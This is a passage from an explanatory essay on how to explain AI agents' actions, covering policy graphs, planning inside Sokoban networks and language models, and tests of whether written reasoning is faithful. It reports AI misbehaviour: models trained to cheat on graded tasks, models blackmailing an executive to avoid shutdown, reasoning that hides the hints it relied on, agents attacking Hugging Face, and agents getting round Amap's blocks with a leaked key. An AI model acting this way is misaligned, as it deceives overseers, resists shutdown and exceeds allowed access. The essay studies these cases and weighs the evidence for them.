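Researchers who know a model's training history can still find it hard to predict how widely a habit will spread. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes two experiments with different results. In 2025 Owain Evans and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code, and it began giving immoral advice on quite different subjects. In 2026 Richard Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the most badly flawed tasks they could find, which encouraged it to cheat. It cheated on other graded tasks but still refused to help with a terrorist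 plot, unless the researchers told it that it would be graded and made a grader clearly visible.

Both teams deliberately trained a model on bad behaviour, so they have much better grounds for blaming the training than anyone has with MJ Rathbun. But "training rewarded bad behaviour" describes both cases fairly well, so it doesn't explain why the effect was broad in one and narrow in the other. The models, the methods and the kind of bad behaviour all differed, and any of these might be the reason.

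### Training in company

Training can also explain how machines behave towards one another. When hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, they formed teams and divided up the work unprompted. Some made sacrifices for the group, according to the publication Understanding AI. Most people who use language models have never seen them do this.

The OpenAI researcher Noam Brown has said in interviews that the company now sometimes trains models alongside other agents. It gives them tools for sending each other messages and encourages them to achieve objectives together. Earlier reasoning models had learned to think alone, and messages from other agents disrupted their work.

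Brown's account gives a structuring cause for teamwork that nobody ordered at the time. If sending messages and dividing labour led to higher rewards in training, the models would have become more likely to do both whenever they met other agents and could communicate. On a selected-effects view, sending messages would then have the function of helping the group succeed.

The sacrifices could have a similar explanation, depending on how OpenAI divided the rewards, which Brown doesn't specify. Suppose an agent can help the others earn 3 more for the group by dropping a subtask worth 1. If each agent were rewarded only for its own work, training would discourage this, because the agent would lose 1. If every agent received the group's total, each would gain 2, and training would encourage the sacrifice even if no agent cared about the others.

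Brown also attributed the improvement to the models becoming more general and more powerful. A capable enough model might work out that dividing the labour makes a large job faster, or imitate the many human teams described in its training text. To find out how much the joint training contributed, researchers could train two copies of a model on the same tasks for the same length of time, one alone and one with other agents. They could then give a new task to a group of instances of each copy and see which group organised itself.

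Even if the copies trained alongside other agents did far better, joint training would explain only why the agents attacked as a team rather than separately. It wouldn't explain why they attacked Hugging Face rather than doing something harmless together, because they got that goal from another agent.

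## Explaining an action by the learned policy

Training shaped the MJ Rathbun agent's policy before the agent encountered Shambaugh. By 11 February 2026, training could affect events only through that policy, so it seems natural to say that the policy explains the attack. This can mean either that the agent had a disposition to attack people who turned it down, or that a particular mechanism inside the model produced an angry post in response to a closed request.

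When a glass falls off a table and breaks, we can explain it in the same two ways. We can say that the glass was fragile, or describe how the cracks spread through it. Anyone who has broken a few glasses can give the first explanation, while the second takes some physics.

### Whether a tendency explains anything

"The agent attacked because its policy made an attack likely" seems only to rename what it is supposed to explain. Philosophers have long criticized such explanations by citing a joke from Molière's play *The Imaginary Invalid*, in which a medical student says that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", meaning a power to put people to sleep.

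The charge is fair if the claim covers only the one case. If all we know about the policy is that it once led the agent to attack somebody, mentioning it adds nothing.

A claim about similar cases is more informative because it could turn out to be false. Suppose researchers put the agent through 1,000 refusals, and it attacks after 60% of those that cite a rule against AI contributors but only 1% of those that say the code is too slow. They would know that the attack on Shambaugh was typical of the agent rather than a fluke, and they could predict its response to the next refusal. They could also say that it would probably have left Shambaugh alone if he had said the code was too slow. Even the student's answer is useful in this way, since it attributes a patient's drowsiness to the opium rather than the warm room.

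Nobody has such figures for the real agent. Even if someone did, the figures would not explain why the two kinds of refusal have such different effects or show what to change inside the model to stop the attacks.

### From recorded behaviour to a policy graph

Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Graphs and Intention*, describe a way to map a machine's tendencies without looking inside it. They use Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks make onion soup together. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup, collect it in a dish and take it to a serving counter. The method has five steps:

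1. **Record the behaviour.** They recorded 1,500 games of up to 400 moves each.
2. **Group the states.** They describe each moment by a few facts, such as what the cook is holding, whether the soup is ready and where the other cook is. Moments with the same description count as one state.
3. **Estimate the transitions.** For each state s, they count how often the cook took each action a, and how often that action led to each next state s′. This gives the probabilities P(a | s) and P(s′ | a, s). The graph has a point for each state and an arrow for each transition.
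4. **Propose desires.** An observer suggests what the cook might be trying to do. A desire consists of a set of states and an action, such as pressing "interact" while holding soup at the serving counter.
5. **Ascribe intentions.** For each state, they calculate the probability that the cook will go on to fulfil the desire, and call this number the cook's intention.

The last step adds up the probabilities of all the paths that lead from the state to the desired action. Suppose a cook at the counter serves the soup 80% of the time and otherwise drops it. Its intention to serve is 0.8. If a cook one step away walks to the counter 90% of the time and otherwise gives up, its intention is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The calculation works backwards from the desired action and ignores contributions that become too small to matter.

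An "intention" in this sense is only a forecast, and it doesn't require the agent to commit to a course of action. For example, even a cook that moves at random has some probability of delivering soup.

### Why the cook picked up the soup

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues chose State 11, a fairly common state, to show how to answer questions with the graph. The cook was a program trained to work with a partner that imitated human players. In State 11, the cook stands in front of a pot of finished soup, holding a dish.

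*What does it intend to do?* It intends to serve soup, with probability 0.505. The observer has to decide how high a probability must be to count as an intention, and here the threshold was 0.5.

*Why does it press "interact"?* Pressing it raises the probability of serving soup by 0.08.

*How will it serve the soup?* It will pick up the soup, turn right, go down and press "interact" again. The probability of serving rises to 0.82 after the first of these moves, then to 0.89 and 1.0. The jump to 0.82 is consistent with a gain of only 0.08 because the "how" answer assumes the best outcome at every step, while the gain allows for less favourable ones.

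A probability of 0.505 is low for a cook that is holding a dish and has soup in front of it. It is low because the partner in State 11 is close to the dishes and may be picking one up. When the partner gets stuck holding a dish, it stops cooking, so the first cook often lets the partner serve instead. An observer who knew only that the cook "wants to serve soup" would have missed this reason.

### Clear answers and correct answers

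State 11 only just meets the threshold of 0.5 for the cook to have an intention. That intention explains why the cook picked up the soup, but the cook fails to do what the explanation predicts almost half the time. With a threshold of 0.6, the cook would have no intention in state 11, and there would be no explanation for why it picked up the soup.

*Intention-aware policy graphs* (Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues, 2024), a longer version of the work, measures both sides of this trade-off. Interpretability is the share of the time in which the cook has some intention above the threshold. Reliability is the probability that the cook will fulfil an intention once it has one. A lower threshold raises interpretability and generally lowers reliability.

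With a threshold of 0.5, one cook had an intention 77% of the time and fulfilled it with a probability of 91%. In a more cramped kitchen, the cooks that specialised in serving were also very reliable, but they had an intention only 15% of the time because they appeared idle for most of the game. The random cook also looked reliable in states where almost any sequence of moves would end in success, but those states came up less than 0.1% of the time. A high reliability score therefore means little without the interpretability score.

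Some gaps in interpretability are informative. In one game, a cook had no intention for about 80 moves. Both pots were full of soup, but the cook needed a dish and its partner kept passing onions over the counter, so the cook's own policy explains very little of the delay.

The grouping of states matters as much as the threshold. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues tested this by building a copy of each cook that chose its actions using only the probabilities in the graph. In a kitchen where a counter separated the two cooks, the original pair earned about 108 points a game. A copy built from descriptions that left out the partner's position earned nothing, and adding the position restored the score to about its original level. A score of zero shows that the graph omits something important, although equal scores don't prove that the copy and the original behave alike.

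A graph can also predict most actions well but not the one that matters. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues imagine an agent at a traffic light that is yellow 50% of the time, red 45% and green 5%. The agent always goes left on yellow, picks at random between left, right and down on red, and always goes up on green, the only move that earns a reward. An observer who groups yellow with green is less uncertain about the next action, on average, than one who groups yellow with red. But the first observer's graph shows an agent that goes up 9% of the time when the light isn't red, while the second's shows that it always goes up on green.

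Montese has applied policy graphs to data from real driving to answer questions such as why a self-driving car stopped. In *Explaining Agent Intentions*, Montese (2026) points out that a high intention score can mean that the car's choices favour a result, or just that the result is easy to reach. Montese proposes comparing the score with the highest score the machine could have reached if it had chosen every action for that result. A cook that serves soup half the time is doing all it can if half is the maximum, but is neglecting the job if it could always have served it. Cano Córdoba and colleagues' intention quotient similarly compares what a car did with what it could have done.

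Policy graphs also contain no information about actions that nobody has recorded. If the cook never put down its dish in State 11, the graph can't show what would have happened if it had. Towards the end of the game with the missing dish, the cook finally had soup in its hands, but an onion lay on the counter in front of it, a situation absent from the recordings. The cook kept turning and pressing "interact" at the onion, and Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues could only guess why.

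### Plans inside a network

Knowing how a learned policy works helps to explain its behaviour in new situations. Researchers have probably got furthest in working this out for networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull a box, so one push into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable.

The networks use a design called DRC, which runs three rounds of internal calculation before each move. Their designers trained them by reward alone, without a separate model of the game for trying out moves. Yet they behave as if they plan. For example, they solve more puzzles when made to stand still for a few moves at the start. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a collection of learned rules of thumb might produce the same behaviour. They count a network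 as planning only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence its actions.

Bush and colleagues first looked for a plan in the network's activations, the numbers it calculates while it runs. The network keeps 32 activations in each layer for every square of the board. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads activations, to predict from those 32 numbers whether the network would later push a box off that square, and in which direction. Another probe predicted the network's movements. Both did far better than probes given only the board.

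When Bush and colleagues drew the predictions as arrows, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In some puzzles, the network started on an obvious but blocked route, then replaced it with a longer one. The predictions became more accurate when the network had extra time before its first move.

A probe can find information that a network never uses, so Bush and colleagues then tried to change the network's plan. They designed puzzles with a short and a long route, where the network normally took the short one. While the network was running, they added the probe's pattern for "never" to the activations for squares on the short route, and the pattern for the correct direction at the start of the long route. If those patterns were the plan, the network should now take the long route.

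| What they changed | Took the long route | With random patterns instead |
|---|---|---|
| The network's own path | 90–99% | 28–34% |
| The path of a box | 56–81% | 4–32% |

The ranges cover the network's three layers. The random patterns gave very uneven results, but the probe's patterns did much better in every layer. The network also finished the puzzle by the long route, rather than making one odd move and returning to its old route, as one would expect if the change had replaced its plan.

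### How the network builds its plan

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that they could read another DRC network's plan without a probe. Certain sets of activations, which they call path channels, each stand for one direction. A high value in a "right" channel at a square means that the network will push a box right when it reaches that square. When they stopped 59 path channels from carrying information from one move to the next, the network's success rate fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the 37 other channels reduced it by 10.5%. The larger number of path channels doesn't explain this difference, because stopping a random 37 of them still reduced the success rate by 41.3%.

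Taufeeque and colleagues also worked out from the network's weights how it builds the plan. Some weights extend routes one square at a time, starting from the boxes and from the targets. When a route runs into a wall, the wall produces negative values that spread back along the route and erase it. When two routes compete for the same box, each suppresses the other until only the stronger one is active. When the researchers removed the weights through which two such routes competed, both routes stayed active.

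The network usually takes the shorter of two routes because the two ends of a shorter route meet sooner. Training deducted 0.1 points for every move, so we might instead explain the choice by a goal of saving moves, but the network's path channels contain no record of a route's length. Taufeeque and colleagues used the effect of which ends meet first to make the network take the longer of two routes. They also got a network trained on boards of 10 by 10 squares to solve one of 40 by 40, by making the weights that extend routes 1.4 times as strong. Neither a list of the network's tendencies nor the goal of saving moves would have suggested that change.

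Taufeeque and colleagues seem too harsh in saying that the earlier probes found a "predictive, not causal" representation, on the grounds that the probes also relied on channels that merely correlated with the plan. In their own test, they changed the network's activations to try to make it take a different action. Patterns from a box probe succeeded 82.5% of the time, against 86.3% for the box channels. The criticism fits the probe for the network's own movements better, since patterns from that probe succeeded only 20.7% of the time, against 53.2% for the corresponding channels.

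### A table that makes the same moves

Like the table of stored answers in Smith and colleagues' thought experiment, a table for Sokoban could store the DRC network's move for each position. A player that followed this table would be purely reactive, because it would make the listed move without considering what comes next.

A policy graph built from the table's games would be the same as one built from the network's games, so any explanation that cites only tendencies applies equally to both. Only the network benefits from extra time, but a larger table could copy this effect by having separate entries for positions that follow a pause, so making them wait would not reliably distinguish a table from the network.

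Changing one entry in the table changes only one move. The next position has its own entry, so the table may well go straight back to the old route, whereas a changed network continues along the new one. The network can also attempt a board it has never been shown, for which the table has no entry. So the network, unlike the table, made a push because of where the push would lead.

This contrast weakens the claim that all explanations by goals are just convenient summaries of behaviour, because researchers found something inside the network that represents future moves and controls present ones. It doesn't settle whether the network has beliefs or desires.

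### Rhymes and accountants

Language models are far larger than Sokoban networks, and evidence that they plan is more mixed. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) asked models to complete rhyming couplets to test whether they settle on a rhyme before starting the second line. For example, after a first line ending in "fright", a model might write a second line ending in "night".

Ma and Rui used probes to look for the upcoming rhyme word in the activations at the line break. In the largest model they tested from each of three families, the probes detected it much more easily there than later in the line. They then replaced the activations at the line break with those from a couplet with a different rhyme. If a model relied on what it had stored there, it should switch to the other rhyme.

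Only Gemma-3-27B did so, in up to 63% of attempts. Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B almost never switched, although their activations at the line break also contained the rhyme. They did change their rhyme when Ma and Rui replaced the activations at the last word of the first line instead. Both models apparently keep using the activations at "fright" as they write, rather than a rhyme stored at the line break. The 63% is rough because it comes from five pairs of prompts, and results varied a good deal between them.

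Three models can complete the same couplet by at least two mechanisms. "It was heading for a rhyme" describes the behaviour of all three, but only Gemma's completion depended on what it had stored at the line break.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026) set a stricter standard in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*. They count a model as planning a word only if something inside the model represents the word, causes the model to produce it later, and causes the model to prepare for it. They point out that a probe could predict the future output of a program that just counts 0, 2, 4, 6, though no one would say the program plans.

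In one test, Hanna and Ameisen gave models the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is", which should continue with "an accountant". A model has to anticipate the noun to choose "an" rather than "a". Of the five sizes of Qwen-3 they analysed in detail, only the largest, with 14 billion weights, did this consistently. They found activity in it that represented "accountant" before it had written either word. Switching this activity off made "an" less likely. When models had wrongly preferred "a", making the activity five times as strong often corrected the mistake. Most of this effect went through other activity that favours "an", so the model was doing more than associating two words that often occur together.

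This is planning over a distance of two words. Hanna and Ameisen found that even the larger Qwen models seldom prepared far ahead for a rhyme when writing couplets, which fits Ma and Rui's result for that family. A post of 1,100 words might therefore come from a model that decided at the start to make Shambaugh the villain, or from one that drifted into it sentence by sentence. We can't tell which from the text alone. If the operator did switch between models, the answer may differ from one post to the next.

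### One goal, many mechanisms

Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that researchers can find goals by looking inside machines. One of their reasons is multiple realisability, which means that systems with different internal arrangements can have the same goal. One mouse might look for cheese by smell and another by remembering a map, or a single mouse might do both. A probe trained to detect one arrangement could miss the other.

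The couplets show that this worry is realistic. Someone who had studied only Gemma would have been wrong to expect a working plan at the line break in Llama. The same experiment also shows that researchers can find out which arrangement a given model uses. Multiple realisability makes it risky to generalise from one machine to another, but it does not prevent an explanation of what each one does.

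It also gives us a reason to keep explanations by tendency, much as List's example of the raised arm did for explanations by intention. To explain why all three models end the line with "night" rather than "morning", we need only know that they tend to rhyme and that the first line ended in "fright". The details of Gemma's mechanism matter when we ask why replacing the activations at the line break changed Gemma's rhyme but not Llama's.

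Rajcic and Søgaard's other reason is that a goal may lie partly outside the machine. They imagine a mouse that has learned to find cheese but is aware only of searching for something yellow. Nothing in its head represents cheese, so a researcher who looked only there would never learn that it was seeking cheese.

This is a good objection to the idea that a goal must be written out in full inside the machine, but explanations of mechanism don't need that idea. The mouse turned left because it registered something yellow there, and this led it to cheese because the cheese in its surroundings is yellow. The explanation needs both facts, and we can test the first by putting down a yellow sponge. Similarly, a path channel represents only that a box will go right from a certain square. To know that the push helps solve the puzzle, we have to look at the board and the rules. Policy graphs avoid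 the problem by defining a desire in terms of situations in the kitchen, rather than anything inside the cook.

### What a thousand sets of weights can show

Rajcic and Søgaard also trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks. Both tasks involved sorting points into two groups, but the positions and spreads of the groups differed between tasks. They then trained other classifiers to predict from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. Once there were enough networks for a reliable result, both linear and non-linear classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goals aren't directly encoded in weights, although they acknowledge that the result may reflect the kind of classifier they used.

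The result can't mean that the weights contain no information about the task, because the weights determine everything a network does. A researcher could run each network on points from both tasks and see which points it sorts correctly. If it sorted both sets equally well, there might be no difference in behaviour for the classifiers to find.

One likely reason for such failures is that raw weights present the information poorly. Swapping two of the units between a network's input and output, along with their connections, doesn't change what the network does. Ten such units can be ordered in about 3.6 million ways, so two networks can have the same mechanism but quite different lists of weights. This difference is much shallower than the one between Gemma and Llama, which rely on different information.

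Sorting points is also a doubtful example of having a goal, because by Butlin's standard a network that learned to sort them from labelled examples would have a function but no goal.

The experiment counts against the ambitious project of building a general detector that would take the weights of any machine and report its goal. It bears much less on the work on Sokoban and rhymes. Bush and colleagues read the activations of a single network while it played Sokoban, and each set of activations belonged to a known square. They didn't need other networks to store plans in the same way. They also checked their reading by changing the activations and watching what the network did, a test that Rajcic and Søgaard did not attempt.

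Taufeeque and colleagues derived an explanation from weights, but they first used activations to work out what each channel represented. They then found the same kinds of weights in four other separately trained networks. Those networks shared a design and a task, so this is only weak evidence about machines in general. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a network of a different design and in a simple version of Pac-Man, but leave open whether other kinds of machines learn to plan in other environments.

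Adding a pattern to a network's activations can put the network into a state that would never arise in normal use, and its behaviour there may be weak evidence of how it usually works. Comparisons with random patterns therefore matter, and it helps that Taufeeque and colleagues reached a similar account of how a network plays Sokoban by tracing its weights.

Outsiders don't have the evidence for either kind of explanation of the MJ Rathbun agent's behaviour. A policy graph needs many recorded refusals, and the agent's public record contains one attack. To study the mechanism, researchers would need the exact input and access to the activations of whichever model was running. They could still rerun the episode if the operator kept the logs and anyone can download the model's weights.

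## The reasons that agents give for their actions

Outsiders can't inspect the MJ Rathbun agent's policy, but they can read its complaint that Shambaugh was prejudiced. Many language models also write out their reasoning before they act, and most will answer if asked afterwards why they did something. These statements explain an action only if the stated reasons helped to produce it.

### Oversleeping and seeing a doctor

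*Do Robots Act for Reasons?* (Sandis, 2021) gives the example of somebody who misses a lecture because they overslept. Oversleeping is a reason why they missed it, but not a reason for which they missed it, because they never weighed it up and decided to stay away. If they keep oversleeping and see a doctor about it, oversleeping is a reason for which they act.

Every machine has reasons why it behaves as it does, which Sandis finds in its programming and surroundings. The closed pull request is a reason why the MJ Rathbun agent published its post. Shambaugh's supposed prejudice would be a reason for which the agent published the post only if the agent acted in light of it.

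In a 1963 essay, the philosopher Donald Davidson pointed out that a person can have a reason for doing something, yet do it for a different reason. For example, a guest with an early train to catch may leave a party out of boredom. Davidson argued that the reason for which someone acts is the one that causes the action.

One possible test of whether an agent acted for the reason it wrote down is to remove or alter that reason. If the agent did act for it, removing the reason should change the act, unless another reason would have led to the same act. Altering the reason should change the act in the direction the alteration implies. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) similarly requires that written reasoning be enough to determine the answer and that the model actually use it. A student who copies a neighbour's answer and then writes a correct proof above it meets only the first condition.

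### Agents that keep their reasons on file

Some agents pass this test because of how programmers build them. A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent stores its beliefs and goals as explicit statements, along with a list of plans in order of preference. Each plan specifies which beliefs it requires, what to do, and how to update the beliefs. The agent takes in new information, picks the first plan whose conditions its beliefs meet, and carries it out.

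Dennis and Oren (2021), in *Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour Through Dialogue*, use a Mars rover as an example. It has to drive to a waypoint and then to a site where it will drill for a sample. An engineer can trace its first move back as follows:

1. Why did the rover drive to the waypoint? It was carrying out its plan for leaving the start.
2. Why that plan? It believed that the terrain was safe and that it was at the start, and it had the goal of reaching the site.
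3. Why did it believe that the terrain was safe? It had received information to that effect.

The questions stop there because the information came from outside the program. They can also stop earlier, if the engineer discovers that the rover has a plan the engineer didn't know about or ranks its plans in an unexpected order.

If someone deletes the belief that the terrain is safe, the plan can't run, so that belief was one of the rover's reasons for driving. False beliefs can also be reasons. The rover's program records that it has reached the waypoint as soon as it orders the move, so if the wheels spin in the sand, the rover will wrongly believe that it has arrived. That belief will still explain what it does next.

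A language model has no stored record of its reasons to consult when it explains an action afterwards. The policy that chose the action also writes the explanation, and nothing in the design guarantees that the explanation draws on what produced the action. Reasoning written before the action is more likely to be relevant, because it becomes part of the input from which the model chooses what to do.

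### Hints in exam questions

Researchers often test written reasoning by adding a hint to a question and checking whether the reasoning acknowledges using it. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with each of six hints towards the same wrong answer. If a model switched to that answer, Young counted the hint as having influenced it. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, then judged whether the written reasoning acknowledged relying on the hint. The reasoning did so in 69.7% of 10,276 cases, but the rate varied with the hint.

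| What the hint told the model | Reasoning that acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believed this answer | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question listed this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expected this answer | 77.7% |
| Somebody had got this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% |

(The sixth hint, which moved the wrong answer to the top of the list, influenced too few answers to compare.)

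Models disclosed breaking rules more often than they disclosed giving in to social pressure. Disclosure rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Size explained little of this variation, since two models with 32 billion weights scored 56.3% and 81.0%. Young thinks training matters more.

Training can also make explanations look better without making them more faithful. *Why2Speak* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning raised agreement from 0.378 to 0.474 between the type of intervention a model described in its reasoning and the correct type. The paper warns that this doesn't show the reasoning became more faithful, because an explanation can describe the situation correctly but misdescribe how the model made its decision.

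The rates in Young's experiment also depend on the judge. A second method, which accepted any telltale phrase, such as a mention of what the professor believed, gave an overall rate of 82.6%. For the professor hint, it gave 97.3% instead of 53.9%, presumably because models usually mentioned the professor but often presented the answer as their own work. Young ran each version of a question only once, so some models may have switched answers for reasons unrelated to the hint.

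People who read only a model's final answer learn much less. A rough keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young suggests that models suppress the information, but the models were prompted only to select an answer, so they may have left it out for brevity.

### Giving an agent the wrong reasoning

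A hint test checks for reasons that a model leaves out. *Position* (2026) describes a test of the reasons a model does give, in which researchers change the factors presented as decisive in its reasoning and see whether its behaviour changes accordingly. Other researchers change the reasoning itself.

In *Computation, Not Memory*, Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) gave two small language models the task of moving log files into an archive without touching locked files. Occasionally, an announcement named a file whose lock had changed without stating whether it was now locked, so the models had to work this out from earlier events. Qwen3-8B aimed 22.8% of its attempts to move or delete a file at locked files when it acted without reasoning, compared with about 2% when it reasoned first.

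Mouseli and Moayedi then wrote pairs of histories that differed only in whether one file was locked, and swapped the reasoning between them. Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 43 of 114 pairs when given the reasoning it had written for the unlocked file, and Qwen3.5-9B did so in 41 of 104. Neither model moved the locked file when given the reasoning it had written for the locked file. The written reasoning was therefore a cause of the act, as Davidson's account requires.

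But when Mouseli and Moayedi changed only the statements about the lock, the decision to move the file changed in just one pair. The model was probably following the rest of the text, which still contained the conclusion that it should move the file, although the lock may not have been the reason. In another set of pairs, where the lock had changed since the start, swapping the reasoning still redirected Qwen3-8B but had little effect on Qwen3.5-9B.

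Reasoning can also influence an act without supplying the reason for it. *When Reasoning Helps Action* (2026) describes a simulated robot whose policy writes out reasoning before the robot moves. Removing the reasoning changed 18.6% of the robot's short sequences of movements, and replacing it with gibberish changed 22.2%. Reversing the stated choice of action, for instance from "grasp" to "release", changed 18.8%, but altered the robot's approach to the object by only 0.1 mm on average. The text affected how the robot moved, but the robot doesn't seem to have acted on what the text meant.

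An agent that follows whatever reasoning it receives isn't ideal either. In *Agentic Critical Training* (2026), researchers gave a model a plausible argument for the wrong one of two actions. The model followed the argument 81.75% of the time before it was trained to judge actions, and 28.25% of the time afterwards. The trained model may have checked the argument against the situation, or it may have paid less attention to arguments in general.

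### Choices that come before their reasons

Written reasoning may come too late to explain a choice. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared what two large models wrote with the answers the models were already likely to give. They used probes to predict the final answer from the models' activations, and also interrupted the models and made them answer at once. On fairly easy questions that mostly required recall, both methods often revealed the final answer long before the text did. On graduate-level science questions, DeepSeek-R1's likely answer developed along with its text, so the reasoning seems to have helped produce the answer. The difference between the two kinds of question was smaller for GPT-OSS-120B.

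In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a mixture of the two in a model that had to fetch a key and get through a locked door. They interrupted its reasoning at many points and made it choose a direction. Its choice typically stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning. When a decision appeared in the text, the choice had nearly always settled earlier, by a median of 523 tokens (words or pieces of words).

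So the model had probably already chosen by the time it wrote a sentence such as "I will go left". But its earlier reasoning could still have helped to make the choice. Its preferred direction changed six times on average before settling, and when Okcu and colleagues inserted reasoning from a different decision, the model's choice followed the inserted text.

They also describe three cases in which the model walked into a wall even though, when asked separately, it correctly answered that the way was blocked. The Mars rover couldn't do this if its plans for moving required a clear path. A language model can correctly report its surroundings without the report affecting what it does.

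Readers can't easily tell which steps in a model's reasoning matter. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) measured a step's importance by having a model finish its reasoning 50 times from just before the step and 50 times from just after it. The step's advantage is the difference in how often the model reached its original answer. In one geometry problem, two steps raised the possibility of a mistake. The first had an advantage of zero. The second identified a wrong sign, and the probability of the model's final answer rose from about 52% to 94%. Other language models reading such reasoning were poor at telling which steps mattered, especially when the answer was correct.

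A step with no advantage can still be useful. If a model is certain to make a necessary calculation, writing it down doesn't change the probability of the answer, but preventing the calculation might.

### Survival and other stated motives

In Anthropic's blackmail scenario, a model learns that an executive is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Some models wrote sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", which look like confessions of motive. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, tested whether such sentences affected what the models did. For each of four models, they took 20 pieces of reasoning that had led to blackmail, removed one sentence at a time and let the model continue 100 times from that point. Models often restate a missing idea a few lines later, so the researchers kept removing it until it stopped reappearing.

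Sentences about self-preservation disappeared after one to four removals, and removing them barely affected the decision. Sentences that set out a plan, such as emailing the executive about the affair, affected it more. The motive the models wrote down was therefore probably not why they committed blackmail. Macar and colleagues don't rule out self-preservation, since it could have influenced the models without appearing in the text.

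They also found that the result depends on how researchers alter the reasoning. Handwritten sentences meant to discourage blackmail had little effect, but similar sentences that the model itself might have written at that point had a much larger effect. The altered words in the robot's reasoning may likewise have had little effect because they clashed with the text around them.

A stated reason can be genuine and still conceal another influence. Macar and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B the same résumés under different names and had it decide whether to interview each candidate for an IT job. Writing that a candidate was overqualified made the model more likely to reject them, so overqualification passes the test as a reason for which the model rejected people. But the candidate's name affected which sentences the model wrote. On average, differences in those sentences statistically accounted for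 77.5% of the gap between its decisions about Black women and white men, although the link was significant for only five of the eight résumés. Ethnicity and sex were apparently reasons why the model decided as it did, and they influenced its decisions largely through the other reasons it stated.

Hints can work in the same way. Macar and colleagues took reasoning that ended in a hinted answer without mentioning the hint, and gave growing portions of it to a model that had never seen the hint. The model gave the hinted answer more often as it received more of the reasoning. They call this "nudged reasoning", and distinguish it from choosing an answer first and inventing a justification afterwards. Du and colleagues found something closer to the latter with a strong hint that raised agreement with the suggested answer from 37% to 95%. The hint had nearly settled the answer, so only 15% of the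 responses contained a reasoning step that mattered to it, compared with 58% without the hint.

### Stockings in a row

People also overlook what influences them. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers judged the quality of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The shoppers favoured the pair on the far right, but none of them gave its position as a reason. When the researchers suggested that position had affected them, nearly all denied it. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their choices with general ideas about why anyone would make them. Such an explanation may be correct, but an onlooker could have given the same one.

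A model that doesn't mention the professor's hint therefore fails a test that people fail too. Failing it doesn't alone show that the model never acts for reasons, just as it doesn't show this about the shoppers, who knew that they were judging stockings. A language model has also learned from a vast number of human explanations, so it can easily produce a plausible one for almost anything it does.

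Comparing models with people doesn't make a model's account of its actions any more reliable. But researchers can restart a model's reasoning from any sentence and see what the model then chooses, which Nisbett and Wilson couldn't do with a shopper.

### Questions for the agents on Tencent's cloud

In October 2026 a journalist asked some misbehaving agents about their motives. The agents ran on the cloud service of the Chinese company Tencent. According to NDTV's *Chinese AI Agents Told Researchers They Were Claude. They Likely Weren't*, they had tried more than 2,600 times to get information from Alibaba's map service Amap, such as which entrance to a zoo most visitors use. When Amap blocked them, some tried workarounds, including a key that a company had exposed in its public code.

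Researchers who call themselves the Swarmchasers published a first report while this was going on. They noticed signs that the agents had read it, and added hidden text inviting the agents to write to an inbox. TechRadar's *‘Thanks again for your help!’* reports that the invitation contained false claims, including that the service had already helped other agents retrieve information. The agents that wrote in may therefore have been looking for help, which could have shaped what they wrote.

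The researchers relayed a question from Dylan Freedman of The New York Times about who the agents were and what motivated them. Infobae's *Agentes de IA chinos se unieron al grupo de agentes de IA* (2026), a Spanish version of Freedman's article, quotes the reply. The agent that replied described itself as a single assistant, Anthropic's Claude. It said a user had asked it to find out what Amap displayed about a tourist site, and it denied taking part in any coordinated action. A Bloomberg column in Mint summed up the agents' motive as answering users' questions "as accurately as possible", although the reply that Infobae quotes doesn't mention accuracy.

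The reply is fairly good evidence of the agent's task. The task was presumably in the agent's input, so the agent only had to repeat it, and the reply fits the requests that the researchers recorded. When agents named the services they had tried to use, their answers also matched the records.

The agent was probably wrong about being Claude, which the researchers thought unlikely given the agents' writing style. The researchers suspect that Tencent had given the agents the instructions from Anthropic's programming software, which tell a model to call itself "Claude Code". If so, the agent was repeating its input both when it was right about the task and when it was wrong about its identity.

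The agent may have been wrong about the user too. The Indian Express' *China’s Tencent says AI agents showed unintended browsing behaviour* reports Tencent's statement that the activity came from evaluations of other companies' models, so the question about the tourist site was probably part of a test. The test is a reason why the agent looked for the information, but it wasn't a reason for which the agent looked if the agent thought a real user had asked the question.

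The agent's denial of coordination is weak evidence by itself, because one agent may not know what the others are doing. The Swarmchasers and Tencent had better grounds for the same conclusion, since they could compare the activity of many agents.

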